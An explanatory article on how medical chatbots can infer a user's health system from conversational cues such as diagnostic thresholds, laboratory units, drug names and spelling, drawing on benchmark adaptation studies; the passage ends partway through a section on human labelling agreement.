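# Inferring a user's health system from conversational cues in medical AI

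## What the user's health system changes in a medical answer

People all over the world ask chatbots built on large language models about their health, and they seldom mention which country they get their care in. The country often makes no difference to the answer, but sometimes it does, because national bodies set different thresholds for the same blood test, regulators approve different medicines, and ambulance numbers vary. In those cases, a chatbot can guess the country from cues in the conversation, such as spelling, units or drug names, or it can ask.

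Take this message: "My HbA1c came back at 5.8%. Is that prediabetes?"

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has glucose attached to it. It reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Prediabetes is the usual name for readings above normal but below the diabetes range.

An HbA1c of 5.8% (about 40 mmol/mol, the unit British guidelines put first) counts as prediabetes in the United States but not in Canada or Britain. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), the chapter that holds for 2026, sets the prediabetes range at 5.7% to 6.4%, or 39 to 47 mmol/mol. In Diabetes Canada's *Definition, Classification and Diagnosis of Diabetes, Prediabetes and Metabolic Syndrome*, which the organisation marks as current, the range starts at 6.0%. The British range also starts at 6.0%,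 or 42 mmol/mol. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, calls 6.0% to 6.4% "high risk" in *Type 2 diabetes* (2012, last updated 2017). NHS Scotland's *Testing for prediabetes* gives the same range but calls it prediabetes.

| Body | HbA1c range | Fasting glucose range | A reading of 5.8% HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Diabetes Association | 5.7–6.4% | 5.6–6.9 mmol/L | prediabetes |
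| Diabetes Canada | 6.0–6.4% | 6.1–6.9 mmol/L | below the range |
| NICE | 6.0–6.4% | 5.5–6.9 mmol/L | below the range |
| NHS Scotland | 6.0–6.4% | 6.1–6.9 mmol/L | below the range |

The bodies agree about the biology. The American Diabetes Association notes that risk is continuous and extends below its own lower limit, and NICE writes that there is no fixed point at which people are or are not at risk. Diabetes Canada acknowledges the American figure but chose to reserve the prediabetes label for a group at higher risk, while granting that levels under 6.0% can also carry raised risk. A Canadian below that level can therefore be told correctly that they don't have prediabetes, but "no, you're fine" would be a poor answer because their risk may still be raised.

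The cutoff determines what care a person is offered. Under NICE's guideline, someone with an HbA1c of 5.8% and a high score on a risk questionnaire counts as "moderate risk", and gets brief help with changing their lifestyle and a reassessment at least every three years. At 6.0%, the same person would get a yearly blood test and the offer of a place on an intensive lifestyle programme.

NHS Scotland makes an exception for women who had diabetes during pregnancy. After the birth, it uses a lower cut-off for them, so a result of 5.7% to 6.4% means high risk of type 2 diabetes. A Scottish woman in this group with a result of 5.8% needs something much closer to the American answer, which a chatbot could easily miss if it knew only her country.

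### What counts as a health system

The right answer depends on the user's health system, meaning the guidelines their doctor follows, the drugs they can get, how they reach a doctor, the emergency lines they can call, and who pays. For most people, this is the system of the country they live in. But country of residence, nationality, language and current location don't always match, and any of them can suggest the wrong system.

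A Canadian on a two-week trip to Tokyo asks about the 5.8% test result her family doctor has just sent her. The Canadian range applies, even though her phone is in Japan. If she gets chest pain that evening, she needs Japan's emergency number, 119. The right health system for a traveller can therefore differ between parts of the same answer.

Migrants are a simpler case, at least in principle. A man who moved from Brazil to Manchester eight years ago may still write in Portuguese and hold a Brazilian passport, but his family doctor there will compare his test result with the British range.

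Some users ask on behalf of someone else. A woman in Toronto might describe the symptoms of her father, who lives in São Paulo. Her spelling and location point to Canada, but the relevant health system is Brazil's, where the ambulance number is 192.

Even knowing the user's country is sometimes not enough. Within the United Kingdom, a fasting glucose of 5.9 mmol/L is in the high-risk range set by NICE in England but below the Scottish range for prediabetes. In the United States, two neighbours with different insurers may be able to afford different doctors.

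### Which parts of an answer change

A useful inventory comes from people who had to move medical answers from one system to another. HealthBench is an open collection of 5,000 health conversations for testing language models, each with criteria that physicians wrote for judging the reply. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, reworked 79 of the patient-facing ones for Japan. They sorted what might need changing under 14 tags, two of which are "other" and "none". For a patient's question these parts matter most:

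- Thresholds and guideline categories. HbA1c is one example. Blood pressure is another, where the Japanese version replaces the American Heart Association's stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension.
- Screening ages and vaccination schedules. England's NHS Health Check, for instance, is for people aged 40 to 74 without certain existing diagnoses.
- Drug names and availability, including dose and whether a pharmacy can sell the drug without a prescription.
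- The route to care. In England a person with a high diabetes risk score goes to a GP or practice nurse for a blood test; elsewhere the first stop may be a clinic of the patient's own choosing.
- Emergency, advice and crisis lines. Japan has 119 for ambulances and #7119 for advice on whether to call one.
- Payment. An American may need to check an insurer's list of in-network providers before booking a screening test. The Japanese version sends people to screening through their municipality, employer or health insurer.

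The remaining tags cover law, the format of medical documents, how common a disease is, diet and lifestyle, language, and dangerous content. These come up less often in ordinary patients' questions, although how common a disease is can change which explanation a doctor considers first.

Physiology is the same in every country. In any of them, anaemia, pregnancy and kidney failure can distort an HbA1c reading, and great thirst, frequent urination and unexplained weight loss are classic symptoms of high blood glucose. Most warning signs also apply everywhere. Someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance in both Japan and the United States, although the emergency number differs.

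### A test to run before any inference

A designer should first check whether the medical answer would differ between the health systems the user could plausibly belong to, which is easier than working out how a chatbot could infer the system. If the answer would be the same, the chatbot can give it without inferring anything.

The four bodies in the table disagree only about HbA1c readings of 5.7%, 5.8% and 5.9%. They all place 5.4% below the intermediate range and 6.2% within it. They all place 6.7% in the range for diabetes and call for a second test if the person has no symptoms. Asking for the country whenever someone mentions HbA1c would therefore bother many people unnecessarily, but never asking would mean that some people with readings from 5.7% to 5.9% got the wrong answer.

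It makes sense to apply the test to each part of an answer separately. At 6.2%, the label doesn't depend on the user's health system, but the next step does, because the lifestyle programmes are British and NICE recommends giving priority to people between 6.2% and 6.4% when places are short. A user who asked only about the label may not need any of that, but one who asks "what should I do now?" does.

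The word "plausibly" also matters because it limits the comparison to systems that fit what the user has said. If someone has already mentioned their GP and the NHS, few systems remain, and the comparison no longer includes the American range. How much weight such a cue deserves is a separate question.

### How often the answer depends on the system

The best evidence comes from two attempts to adapt HealthBench to Japan, both led by Shohei Hisada at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Neither measured the share directly, and their numbers need careful interpretation.

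Both depend on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one conversation, with positive points for things a good reply should contain and negative points for errors or dangers. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. Developers can also use this score for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, each reply gets a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward replies more likely. When the rubric score is the reward, the model learns to produce whatever scores well on the rubric.

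The earlier study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google language model, to classify the 5,000 conversations and their rubrics by whether they applied to Japan. The model rated 4,106 conversations directly applicable, 716 applicable with adjustments and 133 inapplicable. These total 4,955, and the paper does not account for the other 45. The corresponding counts for the rubrics were 1,956, 2,855 and 189.

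The numbers in that second set are almost certainly counts of whole rubrics, although the paper presents them as counts of criteria, which would mean that 61% of HealthBench's criteria need changing for Japan. They add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, and the prompt in the paper's appendix requires one label for all of a conversation's criteria. Rubrics in the later study have about 13 criteria each, so a single American hotline among a dozen sound criteria could be enough to put a rubric in the middle group. That group also includes differences in lifestyle, not just in the health system. No Japanese medical expert checked the labels.

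The contrast between the two sets is still useful to a designer. About 17% of the conversations needed adjusting or did not fit at all, compared with 61% of the rubrics. Questions carry over between health systems better than answers do. For example, anyone anywhere could send the HbA1c message, but the correct reply depends on the user's health system.

Some of the mismatches with Japan's health system were serious. In one conversation, a person with psoriasis could not afford to return to the clinic, and the rubric accepted up to ten nights of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision. Hisada and colleagues note that clobetasol is prescription-only in Japan. Other rubrics called for a US or Russian hotline for a user with suicidal thoughts. Some conversations were about billing Medicare, an American insurance programme, and could not be adapted to Japan by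 editing.

JHealthBench-L is much smaller and was built much more carefully. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted each change using web sources, a specialist physician accepted or rewrote the draft, and two other physicians reviewed the result. Two other language models then each classified the reason for every change twice. All four runs classified 335 of the 1,022 final criteria (about a third) as adaptations to Japanese healthcare. At least one run gave that reason for another 110, so the share could be as high as 44%.

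The figure of one third is probably too high for HealthBench as a whole. Hisada and colleagues drew their cases from 300 candidates, 270 of which GPT-5.5 had already marked as needing minor or major edits. They say the set is not a probability sample, and it leaves out questions from clinicians. HealthBench may also differ from the messages people ordinarily send to chatbots. The results suggest that system-dependent content is common in answers to patients, but a third is not a reliable estimate of its rate.

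In their notes, the physicians recorded changes to guidelines in 19 of the 79 cases, drugs and devices in 15, care pathways in 14, and emergency contacts in 10.

Some of these changes are much easier to make than others. In their instructions for sorting candidates, Hisada and colleagues treated replacing 911 with 119, or converting a unit, as mechanical substitution, which was not enough on its own to classify a case as needing edits. A case needed minor edits if its structure still worked but someone had to confirm the replacements for Japan, and major edits if the clinical actions or the institutions behind them had to change. At the drafting stage, GPT-5.5 sorted the 1,030 translated criteria in a similar way: 504 needed only translation, 347 needed a local replacement, and 179 had to be reworked because the original premise did not hold in Japan.

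A chatbot that only swaps names will handle the first kind and fail on the last. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the product name to a Japanese one would have produced a criterion that penalised a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The physicians who reviewed the set found five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions, though all five looked Japanese. One named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist there.

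Mechanical changes can still matter a great deal to the user. One HealthBench case, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns sudden chest pain. Hisada and colleagues put it to 18 models in Japanese, took three replies from each, and graded all 54 against both a plain translation of the rubric and a localised version. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and no reply met that criterion, but 48 met the localised one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, advised calling 119 and not driving. It scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the localised one.

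Aggregate results hide most of this. The order of the 18 models changed little between the two versions (a rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 would mean the same order), and the mean score rose by only 0.027. But on identical replies, the grader's verdict flipped for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it marked unchanged criteria a second time. These flips are worse for training than for ranking because the reward acts on each reply. A developer who used the translated chest-pain rubric as a reward would teach a model to give people in Japan a Brazilian ambulance number.

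## What laboratory units and drug names reveal

A user who writes "My HbA1c came back at 5.8%" is less likely to be in Britain, where laboratories would normally report the same result as 40 mmol/mol. American and Canadian laboratories both use percentages, so the unit doesn't help distinguish between those two countries, even though 5.8% counts as prediabetes in the United States but not in Canada.

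Most units and drug names make some countries unlikely but leave others possible. They are enough to answer the user's question only if the answer is the same in all the remaining countries.

### Conventional and SI units

Laboratories use two kinds of units to report how much of a substance is in someone's blood. Conventional units measure its mass, usually in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), where a decilitre is a tenth of a litre. SI (International System) units measure the number of molecules, usually in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), where a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules. Because molecules of different substances have different weights, each test needs its own factor to convert between the two.

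A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 mg, so 1 mmol/L is about 180 mg per litre, or 18 mg per decilitre. Dividing a glucose result in mg/dL by 18 therefore converts it to mmol/L. The same method gives the conversion factors for cholesterol and for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. *A Protocol for the Conversion of Clinical Laboratory data* (Lehmann, Worth and Zinder, 1989) listed such factors for the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC), a worldwide group of laboratory specialists' societies.

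| Test | Conventional unit | SI unit | Conventional to SI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | mg/dL | mmol/L | divide by 18 | 99 → 5.5 |
| Cholesterol | mg/dL | mmol/L | multiply by 0.0259 | 200 → 5.2 |
| Creatinine | mg/dL | µmol/L | multiply by 88.4 | 0.9 → 80 |
| HbA1c | % | mmol/mol | subtract 2.15, then multiply by 10.929 | 5.8 → 40 |

HbA1c needs the extra subtraction because its two units come from two reference methods. The percentage comes from the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), an American body that ties results to the large trials linking HbA1c to the complications of diabetes. The IFCC later developed a more specific method, which gave results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. In 2007, the IFCC recommended reporting its results in mmol/mol to prevent confusion with NGSP percentages, according to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*.

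*Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* (Arch, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for converting HbA1c from mmol/mol to a percentage: % = mmol/mol ÷ 10.929 + 2.15. For 40 mmol/mol, that is 3.66 + 2.15, or 5.8%.

Japan and Sweden once had their own percentage scales for HbA1c, and NGSP publishes the equations for converting them. A blood sample that reads 5.8% on the American scale would have read about 5.4% on the Japanese scale and 4.8% on the Swedish one. Japanese clinics moved to the American scale in 2012, so the Japanese scale matters only when someone quotes a result from before then.

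### When a bare number gives away its unit

People often leave out the unit, and even medical databases sometimes lack it. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) cites earlier work that found missing or inconsistent units in up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

The number alone often reveals a lab result's unit. A glucose of 6.4 must be in mmol/L, because 6.4 mg/dL would be less than 0.4 mmol/L, which is too low for the user to be conscious. A glucose of 115 must be in mg/dL, because 115 mmol/L would be more than 2,000 mg/dL. The units for cholesterol, creatinine and HbA1c are even easier to identify. An HbA1c percentage is nearly always between 4 and 15, while the same results in mmol/mol range from about 20 to 140.

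Researchers who clean up medical records use similar reasoning. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* describes a collection of kidney patients' records from several countries, in which some values had no unit. Where possible, the researchers looked at the distribution of all the values from a source and assigned the unit that fitted. A chatbot usually has just one or two values, so it can only check whether each is possible in a given unit.

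For some tests and some values, that check fails:

- A glucose of 30 is dangerously low in mg/dL (1.7 mmol/L) and dangerously high in mmol/L (540 mg/dL). Both are emergencies, and they need opposite treatment. A chatbot should ask about the unit at once, and about symptoms too.
- French laboratories often print glucose in grams per litre. A normal fasting result is then about 0.9, which in mmol/L would be a life-threatening low.
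- A haemoglobin of 8.7 is normal in the Netherlands, where laboratories report it in mmol/L. In g/dL, the usual American unit, it would mean marked anaemia.
- A vitamin D level of 30 is adequate by most guidelines in ng/mL but low in nmol/L.
- Sodium and potassium have the same value in the conventional unit (milliequivalents per litre) and in mmol/L. A potassium of 4.2 reveals nothing about the country.

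A missing decimal point can also make a glucose value ambiguous. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* (2026) reports glucose values such as 45 in routine records and treats 45 as 4.5 mmol/L with the decimal point lost, which converts to 81 mg/dL, a normal result. The researchers could do this because they had the laboratory's reference ranges and could see the pattern in the records. In a single message, 45 could equally be a true reading of 45 mg/dL, which is low enough to need sugar straight away.

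The rule for glucose also assumes that the user means glucose. Someone who writes "my sugar test came back at 6.4" may have a fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L or an HbA1c of 6.4%. The first would suggest that the user is outside the United States, while the second uses the standard American unit. *Change of HbA1c reporting to the new SI units* lists this confusion among Australia's reasons for moving away from percentages in 2011.

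### Which countries use which units

Today's differences in laboratory units between countries go back decades. The IFCC recommended molar units in 1967, and the World Health Organization (WHO) followed in 1977. By 1989, according to Lehmann and colleagues, Australia, Scandinavia and the United Kingdom were largely committed to them. Elsewhere in Europe, adoption ranged from almost 100% in Switzerland to 20% in Italy and 5% in Germany. Canada had converted in 1982, and the United States planned to. Most of Latin America and Asia had not changed, but Lehmann and colleagues expected manufacturers and journals to make it harder to keep the old units.

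That expectation proved wrong for the United States. In *Is it feasible for European laboratories to use SI units in reporting*, Zaninotto, Agnello and colleagues note that the American Diabetes Association's 2024 standards still put mg/dL and % first, with SI values in brackets. They also complain that most manufacturers' instructions treat traditional units as the standard and SI units as the alternative. Italy has moved further, with 25% to 50% of its laboratories using SI units according to a 2023 survey. In *Big data and reference intervals*, Martinez-Sanchez, Marques-Garcia and colleagues (2020) called the switch to SI units a big hurdle in the United States, Germany and Spain.

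Countries divide differently over units for HbA1c. Britain made mmol/mol its clinical standard in June 2011, as Arch and colleagues report. Australia and New Zealand switched too, and bpac, which writes guidance for New Zealand's family doctors, told them to explain to patients that only the reporting had changed. Laboratory societies in Finland and Italy have recommended mmol/mol alone since 2016. In China, *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* calls mmol/mol the international unit and % the common one.

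In a 2014 article in Clinical Laboratory News, American laboratory specialists argued against changing HbA1c units from percentages to mmol/mol. They noted that many patients know their own HbA1c and their target, usually 7%, but don't know the equivalent numbers for most other tests. They warned that the change would be costly, with little benefit and some potential for harm.

| Country | Glucose and cholesterol | Creatinine | HbA1c |
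|---|---|---|---|
| United States | mg/dL | mg/dL | % |
| Canada | mmol/L | µmol/L | % |
| United Kingdom | mmol/L | µmol/L | mmol/mol |
| Australia | mmol/L | µmol/L | mmol/mol, often with % |
| New Zealand | mmol/L | µmol/L | mmol/mol |
| Finland | mmol/L | µmol/L | mmol/mol |
| Italy | mostly mg/dL | mostly mg/dL | mmol/mol |
| Germany | both | both | both |
| Spain | mg/dL | mg/dL | % |
| Japan | mg/dL | mg/dL | % |
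| China | mmol/L | µmol/L | mostly % |

The HbA1c column is based mainly on the laboratory and medical bodies above. The other columns describe common practice, but individual laboratories may differ, so designers should check a row with someone who works locally before relying on it. In Belgium, for example, laboratories had no uniform unit for creatinine. Shi, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, found creatinine recorded in mg/dL, mmol/L and mg% by family doctors in Flanders.

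A glucose value in mmol/L almost rules out the United States, Japan and Spain, but it doesn't help distinguish between Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Finland and China.

Glucose in mg/dL makes those six unlikely, but it is far from proof that the user is American. Laboratories in Japan, India, most of Latin America and much of Europe also use it. Keto-Mojo's 2020 list, *Glucose Measurement Units by Country (mmol/L vs mg/dL)*, gives mg/dL for Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal and Romania. The list is weak evidence for any one country because it comes from a company that sells glucose meters, though it agrees with the laboratory specialists about Germany and Italy.

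A user who gives HbA1c in mmol/mol is very unlikely to be in the United States or Canada, but a percentage rules out almost no country. *Within-subject variation of HbA1c* (2023) notes that many countries still report percentages, and they remain in use even in countries that have officially abandoned them. In the British trial that Arch and colleagues studied, clinics usually recorded both units, years after the official change. An online copy of Therapeutic Guidelines' *Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) units (Appendix 18.1)* describes the same dual reporting in Australia.

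In every row of the table, cholesterol and creatinine use the same system of units as glucose, so they add little once the glucose unit is known. Glucose and HbA1c together are more useful. Canada reports glucose in mmol/L and HbA1c in %, which matches neither US nor current British reports. Italy does the reverse, with glucose mostly in mg/dL and HbA1c in mmol/mol.

If the person with the 5.8% result adds "and my fasting glucose was 5.5", the United States becomes unlikely and Canada fits well. If the second number were 99, which is the same glucose level in different units, Canada would be unlikely instead. A chatbot's confidence after either message should also depend on how many of its users live in each country.

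### Units that come from the chatbot

Chatbots can also introduce units into a conversation, and at least in older models those units were inconsistent. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) sent 726,000 requests to three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A reference interval is the range of results that a laboratory expects in healthy people, usually the middle 95% of their results. Each request asked for the lower and upper limits of one test, with the unit, for an imaginary 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. The prompt was in English and named no country. Meyer and colleagues sent the prompt for each test and sex to each model 100 times, twice a day for five days.

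For 75 tests, fewer than 80% of the repeated answers agreed on how to write the unit. These tests accounted for more than half of all requests, and the researchers left them out of their main analysis.

That result overstates the disagreement because it counts spelling differences, such as "liter" and "litre", and misspellings, such as "millilittre". Meyer and colleagues do not report how often a model switched between mass and molar units, so their study can't show which country's units the models use by default. Some answers did mix two systems, though. One gave the haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45%, when it should have been either 0.36 to 0.45 as a fraction or 36 to 45%.

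The limits varied even in the remaining 47 tests. Meyer and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Its median was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. At the upper limit, the variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly four times that in GPT-4o. All three models are now old. Given the lower variation in GPT-4o, current models may well be steadier, but the study didn't test them.

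Designers should instruct the chatbot to reply in the unit the user gave, because the model may not do so unprompted. They should also not treat a unit as evidence about the user if the chatbot used it first. If the chatbot writes that normal fasting glucose is under 100 mg/dL, and the user answers "then mine is about 106 mg/dL", the user may have converted a result of 5.9 mmol/L to match the reply.

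Meyer and colleagues recommend that public chatbots notice when a question about a laboratory result lacks a reference interval, and ask for it. This can also help a chatbot infer the user's health system, because a user who copies the interval from the report will usually copy the unit too, without having to say where they live.

### Why one drug has several names

A medicine has a brand name, which belongs to a company, and a generic name, which anyone may use. WHO selects generic names for worldwide use, called International Nonproprietary Names (INNs). It published the first list in 1953, when many drugs already had national names.

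The United States still has its own system, in which a council sponsored by American medical, pharmacy and drug-standards organisations chooses United States Adopted Names. For new drugs, these nearly always match the INN. The remaining differences are mostly in older drugs, which include some of the most widely used.

Britain had a third set, the British Approved Names. European law then required INNs on medicine labels, and British manufacturers switched in the early 2000s. Frusemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, became furosemide, and the local anaesthetic lignocaine became lidocaine. Australia made similar changes between 2016 and 2020. The old names are still common in India, and older British and Australian patients use them too. "Frusemide" is therefore evidence that the user is not in the United States, where it was never the usual name, but it does little to show which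 of the other three countries the user lives in.

Most drug names don't indicate which health system a user is in. Metformin, the usual first tablet for type 2 diabetes, and ibuprofen each have the same name in every country discussed here. The names of three common drugs do vary: paracetamol, a painkiller; salbutamol, which opens the airways in asthma; and adrenaline, the emergency treatment for a severe allergic reaction.

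| Name in the message | Countries where it is the usual name | Countries it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol (INN) | United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India, most of Europe | United States, Canada, Japan |
| Acetaminophen | United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Colombia | United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India |
| Salbutamol (INN) | United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, most of Europe | United States |
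| Albuterol | United States | nearly all others |
| Epinephrine (INN) | United States, Canada | United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India |
| Adrenaline | United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan | United States, Canada |

Albuterol is the most informative of these six because hardly anyone outside the United States uses the word. Salbutamol is strong evidence that the user is outside the United States, but it does little to show which country they are in.

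Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, and both names are shortened from para-acetylaminophenol. Canadians as well as Americans use "acetaminophen", so the word cannot show which of the two countries the HbA1c message came from. International writers may give both names, as Lehmann and colleagues do with "Acetaminophen (Paracetamol)" at the top of their conversion list.

In an English message, "acetaminophen" together with "salbutamol" suggests Canada, which shares the first name with the United States and the second with Britain. As with the laboratory units, the pair is more informative than either word alone. Drug names can help in other languages too. A message in Spanish could come from some twenty countries, but "acetaminofén" fits Colombia much better than Spain or Mexico, where people say "paracetamol".

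Adrenaline is an exception to the pattern in which the American drug name differs from the INN, because epinephrine is both. Britain kept "adrenaline" when it replaced most of its other national names with INNs, and British labels carry both names. Americans also talk about adrenaline rushes, so the word is a useful cue only when the user means the drug, as in "they gave me adrenaline in the ambulance".

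### Brand names

A brand name often narrows down the user's likely country more than a generic name does, because a company may use the brand in only a few countries. Paracetamol's brand names are again the best example.

Tylenol is the familiar brand in the United States and Canada, but pharmacies in Brazil, Japan and South Korea also stock it. A user who mentions it is unlikely to be in Britain or Australia. A user who mentions Panadol could be in Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore or much of the Middle East, but is unlikely to be in North America.

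Calpol is a children's syrup in Britain and Ireland, but in India it is better known as a tablet for adults. A parent who writes "I gave her 5 ml of Calpol an hour ago" is therefore probably in Britain or Ireland. Whether the chatbot needs to know which country depends on the advice it is about to give, since 999 reaches an ambulance in both but the 111 advice line is British.

Some brands, such as Ventolin (salbutamol), are sold in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, so an asthma patient who writes "Ventolin" reveals less about their health system than one who writes "albuterol". The same brand name can also refer to different drugs in different countries, and this confusion has injured patients.

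Tablet strength can help identify a user's health system when the drug name doesn't. Regular-strength acetaminophen is 325 mg in the United States and Canada, while the standard British tablet is 500 mg. But American shops also sell 500 mg tablets, so only the 325 mg strength is informative.

### What weakens both cues

The unit in a blood test result depends on where the lab is, and the name a user gives a drug depends on where they learned it. Either place may differ from where the user now gets care. If a traveller in Tokyo shares a Canadian test result, a model needs the unit to interpret the result, but could give the wrong emergency number if it also used the unit to infer the traveller's location.

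The unit on a home glucose meter is a less reliable clue to the user's health system than the unit on a laboratory report. Keto-Mojo and the Chinese manufacturer Sinocare both sell meters in either unit, and Sinocare advises first-time buyers on its *Measurement Unit & Quantity Help* page to check which one their country and doctor prefer. Someone who orders the wrong version, or brings a meter from abroad, will report every reading in a foreign unit. Phone apps have the same problem, because the user or the manufacturer may have left them on another country's setting. An HbA1c result more often comes from a laboratory, so its unit is better evidence of where the user had the test.

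Pasted text can be more misleading. A woman in Leeds might copy a paragraph from an American website about acetaminophen and fasting glucose under 100 mg/dL, then ask "mine was 5.9, is that OK?" The pasted paragraph contains two American cues, but her own result points away from the United States. The chatbot should give her result much more weight, because a number that users report as their own is generally better evidence than one they quote.

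Some users convert their results before they write, perhaps because a website asked for the other unit. The converted number can reveal the original unit. Laboratories normally print glucose in mg/dL as a whole number, so 106.2 mg/dL is unusual. Dividing it by 18 gives exactly 5.9, so the original report was probably in mmol/L.

A foreign drug name can also come from the user's doctor. A physician who trained in India and works in Chicago may say "salbutamol" to patients and write "adrenaline" in notes. If the physician or a patient uses these words with a chatbot, the words will suggest a health system other than the one whose rules apply.

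These errors tend to occur together. Suppose the man who moved from Brazil to Manchester has diabetes. He may still use the meter he brought with him, which shows mg/dL, and he may still call his painkiller Tylenol. Both cues suggest that his care is not British, but both date from his years in Brazil. A chatbot that treated them as independent evidence would be far too sure of that conclusion.

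## What spelling, vocabulary and insurance references reveal

Suppose the person with the 5.8% result adds, "I was anaemic last year. Could that affect it?" It could, in any country. The spelling makes the United States unlikely, since Americans write "anemic", but the user isn't necessarily in Britain. People in Ireland, India, Australia, New Zealand, Nigeria and Singapore also write "anaemic".

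An HbA1c of 5.8% isn't prediabetes in Britain, but it is under the American range, which many doctors in India use. A chatbot that took the spelling "anaemic" as a sign of British care could tell an Indian user that this result isn't prediabetes when their doctor might say it is.

### Spelling

British spelling spread with British rule. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) notes that British conventions often outlasted independence in the schools, courts, newspapers and governments of countries such as India and Nigeria. Health care developed differently across the countries that use British spelling, so a word like "colour" doesn't show which of their systems a user relies on. People in England see a family doctor without paying, Australians have public insurance but often pay part of the doctor's fee, and most Nigerians pay for care themselves.

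Canadians mix British and American spelling. They usually write "colour" and "centre" like the British, but "organize" and "tire" like the Americans. In medicine they mostly use the shorter American forms, such as "anemia" and "hemoglobin", though the Canadian Paediatric Society keeps the British "ae" in its name. "Colour" and "anemia" in the same message therefore suggest Canada, as do "acetaminophen" and "salbutamol" together.

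Some spellings are less informative than they look. "Organise" makes the United States unlikely, but "organize" doesn't rule out Britain, because some British publishers prefer it. British doctors write "fetus" and Australians write "program", so neither spelling shows that a user is American. Nayeem and Rafiei's list of 1,813 matching American and British words treats both "organize" and "program" as American. That is reasonable for comparing two countries, but a chatbot that used the list would assign many Canadians and Australians to the wrong country.

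### Everyday health vocabulary

"A&E", short for accident and emergency, is a common name for a hospital's emergency department in Britain, Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore. Americans and Canadians say "ER", as do many people elsewhere who learned the term from television. Australians often say "ED", as do doctors in many countries. "ED" can also mean erectile dysfunction.

A user who "rang the surgery" probably phoned a family doctor's practice in Britain or Ireland. In American English, "surgery" means an operation, so a chatbot that misses the British meaning could misunderstand the question and get the user's location wrong.

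A few expressions point to India and its neighbours more clearly than any spelling does. Two examples are "prepone", which means to bring an appointment forward, and "lakh", which means 100,000. Someone who writes "they quoted 3 lakh for the operation" is very probably in South Asia. "Kindly advise" is weaker evidence because it is also common in Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines.

### How well software can tell American from British English

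Nayeem and Rafiei also developed DIALIGN, a method for estimating whether a text is closer to American or British English. It splits the text into overlapping sequences of two to five words and discards any that contain names or consist only of very common words such as "the" and "of". It then looks up how often each remaining sequence appears in American and in British books. Each sequence gets a score:

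score = log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency)

A sequence that is eight times as common in American books as in British books scores +3, and one that is four times as common in British books scores −2. DIALIGN multiplies each score by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum, so the weights here are 7/9 and 3/5. A text with only these two sequences would have 2.33 points of American evidence and 1.2 points of British evidence, making its American share 2.33 ÷ 3.53, or 66%. This example leaves out one adjustment, which is that sequences containing a word from the list of 1,813 pairs count 1.5 times as much.

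That share is not the probability that the writer is American, because DIALIGN would score a message with only one usable sequence as 100% American or 100% British, however weak the evidence.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested DIALIGN on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's American news and half from the BBC's coverage of England. It labelled 93.18% correctly. Their reported error rates imply that it mistook about 10% of the British passages for American and about 4% of the American ones for British.

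This result overstates what a chatbot could learn from one health question, for several reasons.

The test could label a message only as American or British. Neither label would identify the health system of a user writing from Lagos or Mumbai.

The passages were also professional journalism from the BBC and HuffPost, where editors apply a consistent house style, while people typing on a phone make mistakes and accept the keyboard's suggestions. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that the two outlets differ in topics and style, and that the labels are based on the publisher, not on anyone's judgement of the language. DIALIGN removes names, but a phrase such as "county council" could still reveal an English news story.

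Length also matters. The American passages averaged 34.4 words and the British ones 24.7, which gives roughly 130 and 90 sequences before filtering. "My HbA1c came back at 5.8%. Is that prediabetes?" has nine words, none of them spelled differently in Britain, and gives at most 26 sequences.

### How well people do

Human readers also struggle to identify varieties of English from short texts. Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the United Kingdom. Two of the researchers, one a native speaker of Indian English and the other of British English, labelled 150 reviews as Australian, Indian, British or "cannot say". They agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.191.

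Kappa shows how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

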